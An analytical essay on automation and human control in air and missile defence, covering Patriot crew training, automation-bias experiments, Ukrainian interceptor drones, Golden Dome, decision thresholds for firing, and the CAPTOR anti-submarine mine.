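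An operator whose average time to veto an engagement equals the time available will be too late in about half of cases. If the operator's times follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 4, the veto arrives in time in 16% of cases when 6 seconds are available and in 93% when 16 are. Those figures assume that the operator recognises the mistake. If the operator recognises only half of the wrong engagements, the 93% falls to about 47%.

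Supervising several engagements at once is much harder. At 5 seconds per track, an operator with 16 seconds can examine three of eight tracks, with almost no time left to stop the weapon from firing at any of them. The automatic weapon fires at every track the operator does not reach. An officer who had to approve each shot would also run out of time, but the weapon would not fire at the tracks left unapproved, and any missiles among them would get through.

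Operators also need more than time. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied 28 air defence systems and concluded that automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Besides the power to abort, they say, operators need to know how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. Operators have to learn how the system works in training, because they can hardly do so in the 5 seconds set aside for understanding a track.

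### What Patriot crews had learned

After Patriot was used against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust its automatic mode, staffed it with less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley thinks this was backwards. Automation often requires more expertise, because an operator needs to understand how the software produces its answers in order to overrule it.

Before the 2003 war, training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Trainees who carried out set procedures correctly could join a unit's crew rotation. Hawley argues that this left operators, like the software, able to handle familiar cases but not strange ones. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

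He wants three changes:

- Crews should start from the assumption that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it.
- They should train on "tough cases" that stretch their understanding, and stay in the job long enough to become good at it.
- Developers should test designs with expert operators while there is still time to change them.

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that crews still made the same kinds of mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

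Hawley warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a warrant officer on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley therefore has a personal stake in this explanation, and he gives no figures comparing well-trained crews with poorly trained ones. He also says his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make, but not when or how often.

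### Experiments on trusting the machine

Experiments can measure the effect of a machine's advice more directly, but their subjects have mostly been students, members of the public, or soldiers doing other jobs.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 undergraduates on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. After about 90 minutes of training, each student used a printed table to choose one of three missiles for a new target, once with a computer's ranking and once without. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because of an intelligence report it could not take into account.

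Students decided faster with the ranking (p < 0.001), but they were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.222). They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024) but took no longer to decide, which suggests that many never noticed the conflict. The intelligence report may also have made the problem harder, and Cummings and Guerlain caution that their test does not prove cause and effect. They still dropped the ranking from their design, so the computer would list the missiles that could reach the target and a person would choose.

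Cummings also cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 subjects, 39 followed wrong instructions from the computer, although they could have checked them. Time pressure may add to this reliance. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues found that people planning missile strikes used the automation more often when rushed, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

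*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with a task closer to air defence. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries saw partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to say whether each was friendly or enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

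Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much. But their percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how willing people were to follow advice, not how often following it led to mistakes. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they got only 53% right during practice, with no time limit and two possible answers.

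Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, an estimated 8% of cadets and 18% of civilians followed it, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

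The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%. This probably overstates their distrust, because the study seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. It counts 516 trials for cadets, close to the 524 we would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and advice in four rounds out of nine).

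West Point cadets may have resisted wrong advice better because of their training, the kind of person who goes there, or the three years between the two surveys. The test was also easier in one respect than supervising a weapon, because participants made up their own minds before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator may see the software's label first. It did not test whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning.

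Soldiers sometimes distrust AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets for strikes. They tended to distrust it, especially when a strike might cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). It is unclear whether air defence crews would be equally wary, because they may be hit within seconds if they turn down an intercept, whereas a rejected strike can often be reconsidered later.

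In Australian simulations run in 2024, people decided whether to shoot, with or without AI labels on the objects in front of them. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found that the labels made no significant difference in simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre on related simulations suggests that people sometimes disregard an AI's data. Radar operators usually cannot see the aircraft, so they have less to check the label against.

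Studies of automation bias disagree partly because they test different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check the answers. Results from novices may therefore overstate the bias of trained crews. But Patriot's operators were professionals doing their own job, and they still accepted wrong labels. Expertise probably helps less when it comes from training that teaches people to trust the machine.

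### Which remedies help

Explanations made the Israeli soldiers less averse to the AI and more thoughtful about its recommendations. An air defence crew, however, needs to reject wrong labels without rejecting right ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that people do better when the design prompts them to check for themselves. Spending five seconds reading an explanation would also use nearly a third of the 16 seconds in the slower Phalanx case. The most useful explanation may be a single fact the operator can read at a glance, such as "climbing" or "IFF receiver faulty".

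Telling operators that an AI aid is well tested can lead them to trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn described the aid as extensively tested in some rounds and still in testing in others. The people who had done best in practice changed their answers about 20% of the time on the advice of the "tested" AI, against 16% for the other. The "tested" AI was no more accurate, because the researchers had chosen at random whether the advice was right. A confidence figure for each track could be more useful if it were reliable, meaning that about nine in ten tracks marked "90% hostile" were hostile. But a figure that was reliable during a missile barrage could be badly wrong on a quiet day, when most tracks are harmless.

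Drills with deliberate machine errors would give crews the tough cases that Hawley wants. If the software is wrong in one engagement in 1,000, a crew that practises 50 engagements a month will see an error about once every 20 months in drills that match the real error rate. If one drill engagement in ten contained a planted error, they would see five a month. But crews might then expect errors at the drill rate in real engagements and stop valid intercepts. Hawley cites no trial of such drills, and Cummings notes conflicting evidence on whether training reduces automation bias.

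Adding a second person to check may help less than expected. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. But Cummings cites research on "social loafing", in which people feel less responsible when they share a task. If each relied on the other and caught only 40%, the pair would catch 64%, slightly more than the 60% one attentive person would catch alone, and they would need time to confer. Two people looking at the same wrong symbol are also likely to make the same mistake. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in the decision, and cites a flight simulation experiment in which people who had to justify their choices showed less automation bias and performed better.

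Slower modes give people more time when the threat is low, and let them practise engagements by hand. The extra time helps if they can use it to find new information. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. An operator deciding whether to fire an interceptor would not have had time to discover it.

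### When approving each shot does worse

Requiring a person to approve every shot can also lead to deaths, because a tired or overloaded person may miss real missiles and still approve mistaken shots. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, accepts that a saturation attack calls for a high level of automation. In such an attack, operators who had to approve each shot could be overwhelmed, and so could supervisors who distrusted the system and kept interfering.

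We can estimate when requiring an operator's approval does more harm than good. Suppose that an automatic mode fires at every track that meets its rule, and that shooting down a harmless aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through. The error rates below are invented.

| Person approving shots | Missiles not approved in time | Harmless tracks approved anyway | Approval beats automatic fire if there is more than |
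|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 5% | 40% | 1 harmless track per 12 missiles |
| Tired | 20% | 80% | 1 harmless track per missile |

The alert operator saves 60% of the harmless aircraft and lets through 5% of the missiles, so requiring approval before firing is worthwhile even if harmless aircraft are fairly rare. The tired operator saves 20% of the harmless aircraft and lets through 20% of the missiles, so requiring approval is worthwhile only if harmless aircraft outnumber missiles.

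In 2003 Patriot engaged two friendly aircraft and nine ballistic missiles, or one friendly aircraft for every 4.5 missiles. By this measure, an alert crew approving each shot would have done better than automatic fire, but a tired crew would have done worse. The comparison is rough because a crew approved one of the two mistaken shots.

The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest when many missiles arrive together, a veto or approval would come too late, and commanders have cleared the area of other aircraft. A narrow firing rule also strengthens it, because fewer harmless tracks can meet the conditions. Requiring a person to approve each shot makes more sense in mixed traffic, if that person is alert and has information the software lacks. None of the experiments above compared a tired crew approving each shot with a tightly limited automatic mode, so the case for automatic fire rests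 on this arithmetic and on Hawley's experience.

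## Defence against drone swarms and long-range missiles

Attack drones and long-range missiles put the most pressure on armed forces to automate their defences, for different reasons. A propeller-driven drone flies slowly enough for a person to approve the shot, but an attacker can send hundreds in a night. A long-range missile may leave defenders a few minutes to respond, and an interceptor that has to hit it while its engines are burning needs nearly all of that time. Ukraine already has weapons in service against drone raids, while Golden Dome, the American plan for missile defence, still consists mainly of contracts, software trials and component tests.

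### Layers of a drone defence

Defenders combine several weapons because each one fails against some drones.

| Layer | How it stops a drone | What software usually does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the radio link or satellite navigation | Detects the signal, picks the frequency | Useless against a drone that steers by its own camera |
| Guns | Hit it with bullets, or burst shells beside it | Tracks and aims, sometimes fires | Short reach; rounds fall to the ground |
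| Lasers | Heat one spot until it fails | Tracks, holds the beam steady | One target at a time; fog and smoke |
| Missiles | Fly to the drone and explode | Tracks, works out the launch, guides the missile | Price and stock |
| Interceptor drones | Ram it or explode beside it | Steers the last part of the flight, on some models | Speed; trained pilots |

Software does much of the tracking and aiming in every row. Deciding which weapon should take which drone is harder. Elbit America, a defence contractor, says its software suggests a weapon to the operator, according to Warrior Maven's *Industry Pursues AI for Golden Dome Homeland Defense*. It might suggest jamming against a swarm, or a weapon without explosives over a town. The company's description is not evidence of how the software performs in combat.

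The order of engagement matters most for a laser. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) points out that a laser has to stay on one target for seconds and cannot switch until it has finished. Suppose a laser has a range of 2 kilometres, burns through a drone in 5 seconds and takes 3 more to move to the next. Drones flying at 50 metres a second cross that distance in 40 seconds, so the laser destroys five and a sixth gets past. If the sixth carries the largest warhead, a better ranking of the targets would have helped the defender more than a better laser. The paper also notes that the specification of one such laser, Firefly, covers what it can detect, track and defeat, but not what it should engage first.

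### Interceptor drones in Ukraine

The main targets of Ukraine's air defences are Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia builds under the name Geran. To stop them, Ukraine increasingly uses small, fast drones that ram a Shahed or explode next to it.

Usually, radars or microphones detect the Shahed and a crew receives its position. A pilot flies the interceptor towards it by video link and looks for it through the camera. On models with onboard guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen and software steers the interceptor for the last few hundred metres. An interceptor used this way is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, because a person has selected the individual target.

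Onboard guidance matters more as the targets get faster. Take an interceptor that flies at 85 metres a second, with a pilot who can make out the target from 500 metres:

| Target | Approach | Closing speed | Time from sighting to contact | Gap closed during a 0.35-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone, 50 m/s | From behind | 35 m/s | 14 s | 12 m |
| Jet drone, 130 m/s | Head-on | 215 m/s | 2.3 s | 75 m |

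The delay allows 0.25 seconds for the pilot to react and 0.1 seconds for the video. A good pilot can correct for 12 metres over 14 seconds. Against the jet, the pilot has time to mark the target but hardly any to steer. The interceptor is slower than the jet, so it cannot make a second pass.

Faster drones also leave less time to react for Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones from trucks. That time can fall from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. The jet in the table is only 2.6 times as fast as the propeller drone, but the time a crew needs to get ready could explain the rest of the tenfold drop. For example, if a group learns of a drone when it is 4.4 kilometres away and needs 28 seconds to prepare, it has 60 seconds left against the propeller drone and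 6 against the jet.

The Sting S, the new interceptor that Katola describes, has destroyed its first jet-powered drones in combat, though this is an early result. Mukhina (2026), in *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*, reports a Ukrainian military spokesperson's view that interceptors for jet drones have tested well but that Ukraine still has to build them in quantity.

A member of Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology cluster, has created a system that automates 95% of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the target, according to 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026). The percentage is a poor guide to human control, because the remaining 5% could be the decision to attack or only the loading of the launcher. It also doesn't show how many crews use the system.

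### What the interception rates measure

Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026, according to Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*. The share that got through therefore fell by half, from about 20% to 10%.

The figures for jet drones are lower and vary widely. In late September 2026, УНН's *Украинские перехватчики уже сбивают более половины реактивных «Шахедов»* (2026) put the share destroyed or jammed at about 55%. On 30 September the Air Force reported a record 84%, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). A month later the General Staff gave a rate of nearly 60% for the Geran-4, a jet model, and 80% in some attacks, according to Murdoch's *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (2026).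 The rate on a good day can differ this much from the long-run average even when the weapons have not changed.

These numbers come from Ukrainian officials and combine several kinds of defence, so they don't measure the success rate of interceptor drones alone. Murdoch's list of defences against the jet drones includes F-16 and Mirage fighters and mobile fire groups, while the УНН and NV figures include jamming. The numbers also don't show how many interceptors Ukraine used for each success. If one interceptor has a 40% chance of hitting its target, three sent one after another have a 78% chance between them, so Ukraine can shoot down most targets even when most interceptors miss.

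These interceptors are cheap enough that defenders can afford some misses. Makers of propeller-driven models generally quote a few thousand dollars each, and a Shahed costs tens of thousands. Three interceptors at $3,000 apiece cost $9,000, which is still less than the drone. In the Red Sea, by contrast, American warships defeated hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant.

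### One drone at a time, or 174

A single propeller drone 10 kilometres away leaves defenders just over three minutes, ample time to approve a shot. But time is of little use without information and authority, as two American cases show. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected the drones but could not establish their intent, and that nobody there had the authority to act. The following month, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. Automatic fire might have saved them, but software that couldn't tell the two drones apart might have shot down the friendly one too.

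A mass attack can also leave too little time for a person to approve fire on each target. NV reports that Ukraine stopped 146 jet drones in one daytime raid. If the 84% interception rate refers to the same raid, Russia sent about 174. An officer who needs 10 seconds for each approval would take 29 minutes to approve fire on all of them, while a jet drone covers 10 kilometres in 77 seconds.

Ukraine can keep people in the loop during such raids by dividing the approvals among many officers. If the 174 drones were spread evenly over the country, 25 officers could each approve strikes on seven within the 77 seconds. But Russia chooses the routes, and if it sends 50 drones through one sector, the officer there can still approve strikes on only seven. The other 24 officers can't help unless they share the tracks and have weapons within range. More pilots and better data links are therefore alternatives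 to automation for handling a swarm, and probably work best when the drones arrive scattered.

A commander can also clear a block of sky of friendly aircraft and authorise fire at everything in it. That one decision covers the whole raid, and the weapons then operate autonomously within the block.

### Airports and cities

Whether to fire at a doubtful track depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the track is hostile, L the loss if a hostile drone gets through, and H the loss if the shot destroys something harmless. Firing does less harm than waiting when

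p × L > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (H + L)

Suppose a drone that gets through kills one person on average. Over a front line with no crewed aircraft nearby, a mistaken shot might destroy one of the defender's own drones, valued at a hundredth of a life. Firing then makes sense if the probability that the target is an attacking drone is above 1%. Over a city, the target might be an ambulance helicopter with five people aboard, which raises the threshold to 83%. Falling wreckage can kill someone even when the shot hits the right target. If it kills 0.2 people on average, the threshold rises to 87%.

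So the same software, with the same accuracy, may be fit to fire automatically at the front but not beside an airport. Harmless tracks also far outnumber hostile ones there, so any given alarm is more likely to be false. Even jamming can disrupt the satellite navigation and radios that airliners use. A defender who has a choice would rather stop the drone over farmland before it reaches the city, and early detection helps with that more than firing faster does.

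### The American guidance of autumn 2026

In the United States, much of the delay comes from offices that must approve equipment before anyone can use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in 2025 to coordinate work against drones. He expanded its role in a memo dated 28 September 2026 and published on 2 October (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo makes the task force a central store for technical data, hazard assessments and safety measures. It also orders a review of how the department requests radio frequencies for counter-drone equipment, and a single process to approve tested software in days or weeks instead of months.

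A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the corrections mainly changed which lawyers handle the legal reviews. Completed reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser, and the guidance no longer includes a line about coordinating reviews before fielding.

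Both versions concern how fast units get equipment and permission to use it. Vincent mentions no change in who must approve a single shot, so the memos are weak evidence that the Pentagon is removing people from decisions to fire. They do change officials' incentives, because an official who refuses a request has to report a risk, while Vincent describes no matching report for one who approves a jammer that later disturbs an airport. The hazard assessments could offset this if the task force takes them seriously. Federal agencies also agreed in November to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety.

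### What exists of Golden Dome

In its most ambitious form, Golden Dome would use satellites to spot a missile launch and send an interceptor already in orbit to hit the missile while its engines are still burning. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) explains that striking this early is attractive because the missile has not yet released its warhead or any decoys. Nobody has such interceptors in operation, and the Pentagon has not published an overall design.

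Officials have mostly described more modest plans. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that a stage due by 2028 would link existing defences to protect against a "rogue nation" or an attack meant to kill the country's leaders. Newer technologies, including lasers, would follow by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

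The Space Force is running a prize contest among 12 contractors for the orbital interceptors. All 12 have passed ground tests, though they did not all demonstrate the same things, and flight tests begin in 2027. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) reports that Guetlein will not decide on production until the contest shows that the interceptors are effective and affordable.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what policies will cost for Congress, designed its own version from the president's order. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that this version needs 7,800 interceptor satellites to engage ten missiles launched together. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the system would need roughly 30,000 over two decades. They account for $743 billion of the $1.2 trillion total. Without them the system would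 cost $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026), but would no longer meet the order's requirements. Guetlein estimates that his own programme will cost $185 billion over ten years. He has said that outsiders misunderstand its design, but this is hard to judge while the design is secret.

Golden Dome's software is further along than its interceptors. The first large trials tested whether the software could connect sensors and weapons in new ways, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in New Mexico in June. Albon reports that the Pentagon's independent testing office did not oversee that trial, and that a separate body leads the checks in coordination with that office. No published result shows how often the software assigned the right weapon, or how it handled a rocket that was not a threat.

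Golden Dome may fail for lack of money before it fails for technical reasons. Guetlein warned in August that without a new way to pay for 2027 "there is no Golden Dome". Even if Congress finds one, a former defence official doubts that a project so closely tied to President Trump will outlast his term (Waterman, 2026, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*).

### Who would give the order

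Guetlein has given the clearest official account of human authority over the system. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, he said on 14 September 2026 that it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military can automate more of it as the threat speeds up.

People with less authority to commit the Pentagon have gone further. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the system must be fully autonomous (Sherman, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025). Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton spoke of moving people from in the loop to on the loop, and of cutting a firing crew from a dozen to two. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) quotes him and describes Pentagon slides with an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", which officials did not explain. In 2020, before the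 programme began, the general in charge of North American air defence told senators that he wanted to move to a human on the loop, according to Thompson's *Military AI*.

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think Guetlein's answer leaves out the most important issue. They write that automation rises with the threat, but ask who decides that the threat has risen. They also ask which targets the system should not engage, and what happens once an enemy learns what triggers the increase in automation.

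Allowing time for a human decision also requires more interceptors. In the American Physical Society's estimate, allowing 30 seconds raised the number needed against one fast-burning missile from 1,600 to 3,600. If the Pentagon bought 1,600 and kept a person in the loop in peacetime, it would have 44% of the interceptors it needed. Anyone who wants a human decision to be workable therefore has to pay for the extra interceptors years earlier, when ordering the satellites.

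With the smaller number, someone has to authorise firing before the launch. The president or a commander might allow the system, for the next 12 hours, to engage up to four rockets from a named region, provided that two kinds of sensor agree and the launch matches no announced space flight. This is the captain's rule for the strait on a much larger scale, and a person can take hours to consider it.

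Golden Dome's stated priority includes defending against attacks on the national leadership. An enemy attempting a surprise attack of this kind would presumably strike in peacetime, when the system is waiting for a human decision and the people who could change that setting are among the targets. This problem is less severe for the stage due in 2028, because existing interceptors mostly hit warheads later in flight. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) describes a notional design in which each layer could keep working if it lost contact with national command, but this helps only if somebody has already given the layer's crew, or its software, permission to fire.

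Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest learning from Israel's civil defence command, whose system can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, without human involvement. Officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The rehearsal is a useful example, but a false intercept is more serious than a false warning, because it destroys somebody's rocket rather than sending people to a shelter for a few minutes. The United States also has not had thousands of attacks on its own territory to practise with.

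### Shooting at the wrong rocket

A rocket carrying a satellite and one carrying a warhead can look much alike in their first minutes. Countries other than the United States made about 100 orbital launches in 2024, a pace that would produce 2,000 over the 20 years that CBO considered. Software that wrongly engaged one in 1,000 would hit two of them on average. Reducing that number to 0.1 would require an error rate of one in 20,000, and demonstrating that rate would take about 60,000 harmless launches without a mistake. At roughly 100 launches a year, the evidence would have to come almost entirely from simulation.

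The lost interceptors would be a small part of the damage. CBO prices each satellite at $22 million, so two wasted shots would cost $44 million, while the payload they destroyed might be worth several times that. The rocket might also be carrying a crew, since Russia and China both launch people into orbit. Killing them would be a use of force against a nuclear-armed state in peacetime. Destroying an unarmed test missile would probably kill nobody, but the country that launched it might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it. Wreckage, or a warhead that survives the hit on its booster, would fall along the flight path, perhaps in a third country.

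Advance notice of a launch reduces the risk but does not remove it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never got to the radar crews. The Russians watched the rocket for several minutes before it was clear that it was not coming towards them, and a boost-phase interceptor would have had to be launched before then.

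A rule can exclude announced launches and launches from known spaceports. An attacker could exploit this by announcing a satellite launch and sending a warhead instead, or by firing from near a spaceport. Still, the exclusion seems worth the risk in peacetime, when nearly every launch is harmless. During a war, commanders might reasonably drop it for launches from enemy territory.

### When both sides are automated

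It is already out of date to treat the attacker as a fixed problem for the defender's software. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wants American forces to assume that they will be "hunted by autonomous systems" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). An attacker who can adjust drones between raids will look for mistakes that the defender's software makes.

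Decoys are the cheapest way to exhaust a defender's interceptors. Suppose an attacker sends 100 armed drones. The defender has 120 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting, and can fire again after a miss.

| Attack and defence | Armed drones that get through | Interceptors left |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 4 | 0 |
| 100 decoys, and the defender can't tell them apart | 52 | 0 |
| 100 decoys, and a classifier that labels 90% of each kind correctly | 14 | 0 |
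| The same, after the attacker disguises armed drones so that the classifier dismisses half of them | 50 | 45 |

A good classifier restores most of the protection lost to decoys. Once the attacker has learned to fool it, the defender does about as badly as with no classifier, and ends the raid with 45 interceptors unused because the software mistook real weapons for decoys. A person might notice that supposed decoys were exploding and order fire at everything. The software would correct the error only if its designers had built in such a check, and if every battery ran the same version, they would all fail in the same way on the same night.

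Orbital interceptors face a similar problem. Hitting a missile early avoids the decoys it would release later, but an attacker can launch cheap rockets that burn like long-range missiles. A defence sized for ten missiles could use up all its interceptors within range on ten of these rockets. The satellites move at nearly 8 kilometres a second, so others would come into range within minutes, and the attacker would have to launch the real missiles soon after the decoys. A country with a large arsenal could do without decoys. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm its notional system with their current forces.

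An enemy may also exploit the switch between settings. A few threatening launches could push the system into automatic mode, where it might waste interceptors or hit the wrong target. The enemy could also keep its activity just below the level that triggers automatic mode until the real attack. Keeping the triggers secret makes both tactics harder, but it also means the other side cannot be sure which of its own movements might set off the defence.

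Escalation is harder to quantify, because no public case shows a fight between two automatic systems growing into a wider war. In a hypothetical case, one side's drones patrol near a border, and a battery on the other side automatically shoots one down. The remaining drones have orders to attack any radar that guides fire at them, so they attack the battery's radar. A second battery treats that as the start of a raid and fires on the launch site. If each response takes 6 seconds, ten can occur in the first minute, before either commander has finished reading the first report. Scharre compares the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped drive American share prices down and up again within minutes. No one can halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

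Each side would also have to work out what the other had meant. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that an adversary will struggle to read American intentions from a process that Americans cannot reconstruct. It proposes that such systems record their observations and the confidence attached to them, the options considered and their scores, and the software version. After a mistaken intercept, those records could help a president explain within the hour that it was a mistake, though the other government would still have to believe the explanation.

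The chain in the border example depended on automatic fire at radars and launch sites, where people work. If both sides had limited automatic fire to drones and missiles already in the air, the exchange would have stopped after the first shot, with one drone lost.

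## Submarines and fighter aircraft as targets

A navy that limited automatic fire to missiles and drones already in flight would still have to deal with the submarines and fighters that launch weapons at it. Sinking a submarine can kill about 30 to 150 people, and shooting down a fighter kills its crew of one or two unless they eject. Engineers have nevertheless automated parts of both kinds of attack for decades. They did this for attacks on submarines largely because nobody could contact an underwater weapon once it was in place. Automation also helps in air combat, where a missile that guides itself lets the pilot turn away after firing.

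### Finding a submarine by sound

Light and radar hardly penetrate seawater, so navies look for submarines with sonar. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance but alerts the submarine's crew. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so the echo from a submarine 10 kilometres away arrives about 13 seconds after the pulse is sent. Passive sonar only listens. It gives a direction, and the operator usually needs several bearings from different positions to work out the distance.

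A passive sonar can detect a submarine when this sum, in decibels, is above zero:

source level − transmission loss − background noise + array gain − detection threshold

The source level is the submarine's loudness a metre away. Array gain is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones, and the threshold is the margin the equipment needs. In the simplest case, transmission loss is 20 times the logarithm of the distance in metres. If a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, and the background noise is 70, the gain 15 and the threshold 5, the sonar can detect it with a transmission loss of up to 60 decibels, which corresponds to a range of 1,000 metres. If a storm adds 10 decibels of noise, the range drops to about 320 metres. Layers of warm and cold water also bend sound, so a submarine can go undetected within the calculated range.

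Software classifies a sound by comparing it with a library of known sounds. A seven-bladed propeller turning once a second produces a beat seven times a second, and pumps and generators add their own tones. The match may be poor if the submarine is moving slowly or a trawler is passing overhead. Wrecks, whales and shoals of fish can return misleading echoes to active sonar.

Even a good match may show the type of submarine but not whose it is. Greece and Turkey, for example, both operate German-designed Type 209s. Submarines also have no routine equivalent of IFF, because answering a query would give away their position. Navies keep their own submarines in separate areas instead, so a hunter may treat a contact as hostile partly because no friendly submarine should be there.

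### Why radio fails

Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. A signal's strength falls to 37% over a distance of roughly

δ ≈ 250 ÷ √f

where δ is in metres and f is the frequency in hertz. At 1 megahertz, that distance is 25 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz, a frequency suited to reaching submarines just below the surface, it is 1.8 metres. At 76 hertz, which the US Navy once used for deeper submarines, it is 29 metres, but such a slow signal takes minutes to carry a few letters and needs an enormous transmitter.

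A weapon on the seabed could have a cable to a buoy, though the buoy might reveal the weapon's position. Sound carries further underwater than radio, but an acoustic message from 15 kilometres away takes 10 seconds to arrive, and noise may garble it. A supervisor ashore could therefore be unable to stop the shot even with minutes to think.

### CAPTOR, from laying to impact

The US Navy's answer was to leave the decision to the weapon. It fielded CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", in 1979. Descriptions by VP-4 Association, a US Navy patrol squadron's association, and FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering* give the following sequence:

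1. An aircraft or submarine lays the mine in deep water.
2. An anchor holds it in place, with the case moored at a preset depth.
3. The mine listens with passive sonar, and its computer separates submarines from surface ships by their sound.
4. When a submarine passes close by, the case releases a Mk 46 torpedo.
5. The torpedo homes on the submarine's sound and explodes against the hull.

A CAPTOR mine fires its torpedo without anyone approving the shot. Because the torpedo can chase a vessel, each mine covers a larger area than an ordinary mine, which a vessel must come very near to set off.

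Work (2021), a former US deputy defence secretary, judges in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the CAPTOR mine was extremely unlikely to attack the wrong target. He reasons that there were no civilian objects underwater, that the mine ignored surface ships, and that friendly submarines would know where the minefields were.

The first reason is nearly right, because research and tourist submersibles are rare, especially in deep water during a war. The second depends on how well the software worked in noisy water. The third protects only crews who have received the warning and can navigate accurately. A neutral country's submarine might not have received a warning, and if it were the same type as an enemy submarine, the two could sound much alike.

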